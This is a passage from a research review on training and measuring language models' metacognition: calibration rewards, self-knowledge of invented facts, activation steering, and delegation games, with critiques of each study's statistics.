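In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Sangjun Park and colleagues trained self-knowledge with an evolutionary method. They made many copies of a model with small random changes to its weights, scored each copy, and moved the original's weights towards those of the copies that scored best. A copy earned one point for answering a trivia question correctly. It earned another if, when asked separately whether it knew the answer, it said "yes" and its answer was right, or "no" and its answer was wrong. If only the second point had counted,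 a model could have earned full marks by always answering wrongly and saying "no".

| Model | Accuracy | Claims to know | Type-2 d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% → 42% | 54% → 38% | 0.20 → 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% → 51% | 18% → 51% | 0.29 → 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50% → 61% | 36% → 68% | 0.64 → 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 47% → 56% | 19% → 53% | 0.04 → 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54% → 56% | 15% → 58% | 0.20 → 0.89 |

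Sensitivity rose in all five models. The models didn't give their confidence as percentages, so the closest measure of calibration is the gap between how often they claimed to know and how often they were right. That gap shrank in every model, and for Llama it fell from 39 points to 2. Accuracy rose by 9 to 16 points in three models, which is unsurprising because half the reward was for correct answers. The smallest model is the best evidence that sensitivity can improve without accuracy improving, because its accuracy fell by a point.

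Park and colleagues tried to separate knowledge from self-knowledge more directly. They first taught Qwen2.5 1.5B a set of invented facts, which raised its accuracy on questions about them from 1% to 52% but left its d′ for self-knowledge at about 0.2. When they trained its self-knowledge on ordinary trivia, its d′ on the invented facts rose to 0.65 and its accuracy stayed at 51%. Each ability seems to have changed without the other.

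The first and last d′ values are both shaky. The first was measured at 1% accuracy, so it rests on very few right answers, and the last rests on very few claims to know. After the final step, the model's claims about whether it knew the answer matched whether it answered correctly on 49.0% of questions. A model with the same accuracy that always said "no" would have matched on 48.9%, so this model must have denied knowing nearly all the invented facts, including the half it could answer.

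The training also affected control. With a prompt that allowed "I don't know" as an answer, which the three Qwen models had never seen in training, the share of appropriate choices to answer or abstain rose from 52% to 65% in the smallest model, from 60% to 78% in the middle one and from 60% to 67% in the largest. This suggests that a gain in monitoring can carry over to control without separate training. But the score doesn't correct for how often a model abstains, so some of the gain may come from the models being more willing to say "I don't know" in general.

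Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward that developers use to train reasoning models. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as real knowledge. Their version subtracts the Brier score for the confidence q that the model states:

reward = o − (q − o)²

where o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with a chance p of being right, the average reward is

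p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

This is highest when q equals p, where it equals p². The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right, so it has no reason to give a bad answer on purpose and report low confidence in it.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, and tested it on new HotpotQA questions and six other benchmarks.

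| | Untrained | Usual reward | Reward with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA: ROC area | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Other benchmarks: accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Other benchmarks: calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Other benchmarks: ROC area | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The usual reward raised accuracy by 23 points without improving the sensitivity of stated confidence. Calibration error fell on HotpotQA, but only because the model was right more often. Its error of 0.37 equals the share of questions it got wrong, as it would for a model that always claimed near-certainty. Adding confidence to the reward produced almost the same accuracy and far better calibration and sensitivity. Training the same base model with each reward therefore produced two models with similar capability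 but very different metacognition.

A variant trained on mathematics showed the opposite pattern. Damani and colleagues first showed the model 500 worked examples of how to analyse uncertainty, then applied the same reward. On other subjects, this model had the best calibration of all the models they trained, but its accuracy dropped significantly, possibly because the examples made it forget some of what it knew.

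### Whether training adds self-knowledge

Much of the gain in these studies seems to come from making stated confidence reflect information that the model already had. Before any training, the agreement among ten answers from GPT-4.1-mini separated its right answers from its wrong ones with ROC areas of 0.71 for academic questions, 0.80 for mathematics and 0.79 for trivia. The ROC areas for its stated confidence were only 0.52, 0.53 and 0.75. Training raised these to 0.67, 0.77 and 0.86, so for academic questions and mathematics, the confidence stated in a single attempt became roughly as informative as the agreement among ten answers had been before training.

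Damani and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. The model trained with the usual reward stated complete confidence in everything, but the probabilities it assigned to the words of its HotpotQA answers gave an area of 0.72, slightly better than the 0.69 from the stated confidence of the model trained to report it. The usual reward had therefore not erased the information. On the six other benchmarks, however, stated confidence did better (0.68 against 0.60). The model trained to state its confidence wrote an analysis of its uncertainty first, which may have produced information that its answer probabilities didn't contain. Similarly, some reasoning models in Moran and Whiting's data solved a problem when asked only whether they could.

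In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the correct option. On new topics, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.73 with the actual probabilities. Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04. Part of that difference may come from reading the trained prediction off the model's activations instead of asking the model for a number.

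A model could make such predictions from how concentrated its probabilities are, even if it can't tell whether they favour the right option. Yax and colleagues measured this concentration as

consistency = 1 − H(p) / log M

where M is the number of options and H(p) is higher the more evenly the model spreads its probability over them. A model that puts 97% on one wrong option and 1% on each of three others has a consistency of 0.88, although it would pick the right answer only once in a hundred tries.

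After training, models' predictions of their own results followed accuracy on questions close to the training data and consistency on questions further away. On new medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, they correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). When models trained on arithmetic predicted their results in science and medicine, their predictions went back to following consistency and were badly wrong on questions where the models reliably chose the same wrong option.

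Yax and colleagues compare the link between the model's predictions and its consistency to first-person knowledge, because the model uses information about its own state. They compare the link with accuracy to what an outside observer learns from a record of someone's results. The predictions came to track consistency early in training, and this carried over to other subjects. They came to track accuracy later, and this link mostly disappeared when the researchers took the predictions from the middle of the network instead of the end.

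A single predictor trained to minimise its average error would behave the same way, so following accuracy and following consistency need not be separate abilities. The predictor can follow accuracy where it has learned which confident answers tend to be wrong, and consistency is its best guide elsewhere. Whether there is one ability or two, a test of monitoring close to the training data and one far from it can measure different things in the same model. The result also suggests why calibration training may not help with confident errors in an unfamiliar field, the errors users most need to find.

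### Reducing a model's competence

Researchers can also damage a model's knowledge or reasoning, rather than improve its self-assessment, and measure how its confidence responds. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* (2026) compares several ways of doing this, including using a smaller model, partly degrading a model's memory, cutting its reasoning short and storing its weights with less precision. It also tests models that draw their answers from supplied evidence.

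The paper reports that equally accurate models differed dramatically in overconfidence depending on how they came by that accuracy, so accuracy does not determine calibration. Partial or outdated memory led to much more overconfidence than either complete ignorance or reasoning from evidence. Within narrow ranges of damage, models stayed highly confident after losing much of their ability. A model that learned the name of a company's former chief executive, for example, may give it confidently because nothing in its memory marks the name as out of date.

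This is evidence that calibration and capability are not the same thing. It is weaker evidence about sensitivity, because a damaged model could become overconfident on every question and still rank its answers as well as before. Cacioli's temperature experiment measured sensitivity as accuracy fell, but it did not damage the models' memory.

### Steering internal states

Training alters many weights at once. Steering is more selective because it changes a model's activations along one direction while the model runs and leaves the weights alone. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) steered six states, including awareness of being evaluated, self-assessed capability, perceived risk and effort. They wrote 200 pairs of prompts for each state. For self-assessed capability, one prompt told the model it was an experienced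 mathematical expert, and the other told it that it was a small model that often makes mistakes.

Simple classifiers could identify from the activations which prompt of a pair the model had received. Average accuracy rose from 63% in a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 85% at 14 billion and nearly 100% at 30 billion. The directions the classifiers used for the six states were almost perpendicular to one another, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that the states are structurally independent.

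Perpendicular directions are weak evidence of independence. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, two directions chosen at random have an average absolute cosine of about 0.01, where 0 means perpendicular, so almost any two will look unrelated. The average in the study was below 0.06. But a single component explained 68% to 97% of the variance in how the prompts shifted average activations. Li and colleagues attribute this component to a shared signal that someone has modified the prompt. As in the factor analyses, whether metacognition looks like one ability or several depends on which numbers the researchers analyse.

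Steering tests whether these directions affect behaviour. Pushing Qwen3-14B towards high self-assessed capability raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 25% to 44%. Pushing the 30-billion-parameter model along the effort direction shortened its answers by 28% and raised accuracy from 81% to 88%. Steering the state for the audience's expertise had almost no effect, even though the larger Qwen models' activations differed clearly between prompts asking for an explanation to a researcher and to a small child. Li and colleagues conclude that a model can encode a state without acting on it.

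That conclusion resembles monitoring without control, but these states differ from what other studies measure as monitoring. A classifier that detects the sentence "you often make mistakes" isn't detecting the model's own estimate of whether its next answer is right. Steering may also have failed for one state only because it was too weak, since the experiment used a single strength in each direction. And 25% is a very low starting score in school mathematics for a model of this size, so steering may partly have changed whether the model finished its answers in the expected form.

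Li and colleagues also pushed along all six directions at once and counted how many of the six behaviours moved as predicted. Five did in the 30-billion-parameter model, and four did in the largest model. If each behaviour had an even chance of moving either way, at least five would move as predicted 11% of the time, and at least four would 34% of the time. The counts are therefore weak evidence that researchers can control the states independently.

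### Acting on confidence without reporting it

Training a model to state its confidence can't show how it would act on that confidence. The two games in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* require a model to act without reporting its confidence. In the Delegate Game, the model first sees how a simulated teammate performed on 50 questions. For each new question, it then chooses whether to answer or let the teammate answer, aiming to get as many right as possible between them. Ackerman had already recorded which questions the model gets right by itself.

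Ackerman tested 17 models and found that the better ones tended to hand over the questions they would have got wrong. When he controlled for surface signs of difficulty, the correlations peaked at about 0.3 to 0.5. The models relied heavily on those signs, sometimes instead of any internal signal.

*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an earlier report on the game, separates poor discrimination from a bad threshold. Eight of 11 models improved the team's accuracy on multiple-choice science questions, but only two did on short factual questions. Some of the failures came from delegating too often, as Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did, or too rarely, as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Correlating each model's choices with its earlier results showed that most models had some discrimination on every set of questions, with a maximum correlation of 0.32. Looking only at the team's score would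 have hidden this usable link between monitoring and control, which could also happen in *MIRROR*.

The Second Chance Game asks whether a model can tell what it would have answered. The model sees a question again, without its earlier answer, and learns that the answer was wrong and that it should choose another. In a comparison condition, it learns only that its response was lost. The score is

lift = (change rate if "wrong" − change rate if "lost") / (1 − change rate if "lost")

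A model that changes 60% of its answers in the first condition and 20% in the second scores 0.5. To reliably avoid its earlier answer, a model has to work out what that answer was.

Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed, on both sets of questions, self-modelling that other strategies, such as choosing at random, couldn't explain. This pattern differed from the one in the Delegate Game, and Ackerman concludes that self-modelling and confidence assessment are separate skills. GPT-4.1 showed self-modelling even though the earlier report found its use of confidence weak compared with GPT-4o's.

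This conclusion is based on differences between models, so it has the same limits as the benchmark dissociations, and the three successful models come from the same developer. Models also score higher in the game if they accept the claim that an answer was wrong. A model that rarely changes its answers when challenged might keep one even if it can identify exactly what it said before. Repeating the game with models trained to be more or less agreeable would show how much agreeableness affects the score.

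### From trained models to released ones

The training experiments show which abilities can change separately, but not how abilities vary among the models that companies release. Some developers may train several of these abilities together, as Steyvers and colleagues did on a small scale with GPT-4.1-mini. If they do, the abilities will correlate across a set of models even if each can improve without the others.

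Most of the trained models are also small. The studies of the evolutionary method and the reward with confidence used models with at most 7 billion parameters, and Yax and colleagues used models that were not much larger. Larger models might share either more or less of what they learn between tasks. Neither possibility can be ruled out, because the study of rating and comparing included only two models, and joint training had opposite effects on their comparisons.

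These experiments provide the least evidence about resistance to pressure. Steyvers and colleagues list abstention, error detection and answer revision among the tasks that researchers still need to test. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model to state its confidence accurately and another to reject bad arguments while accepting good ones, while holding accuracy constant. Each copy would then take the other's test. The tests would cover subjects that neither copy had seen in training and include both valid and invalid challenges.
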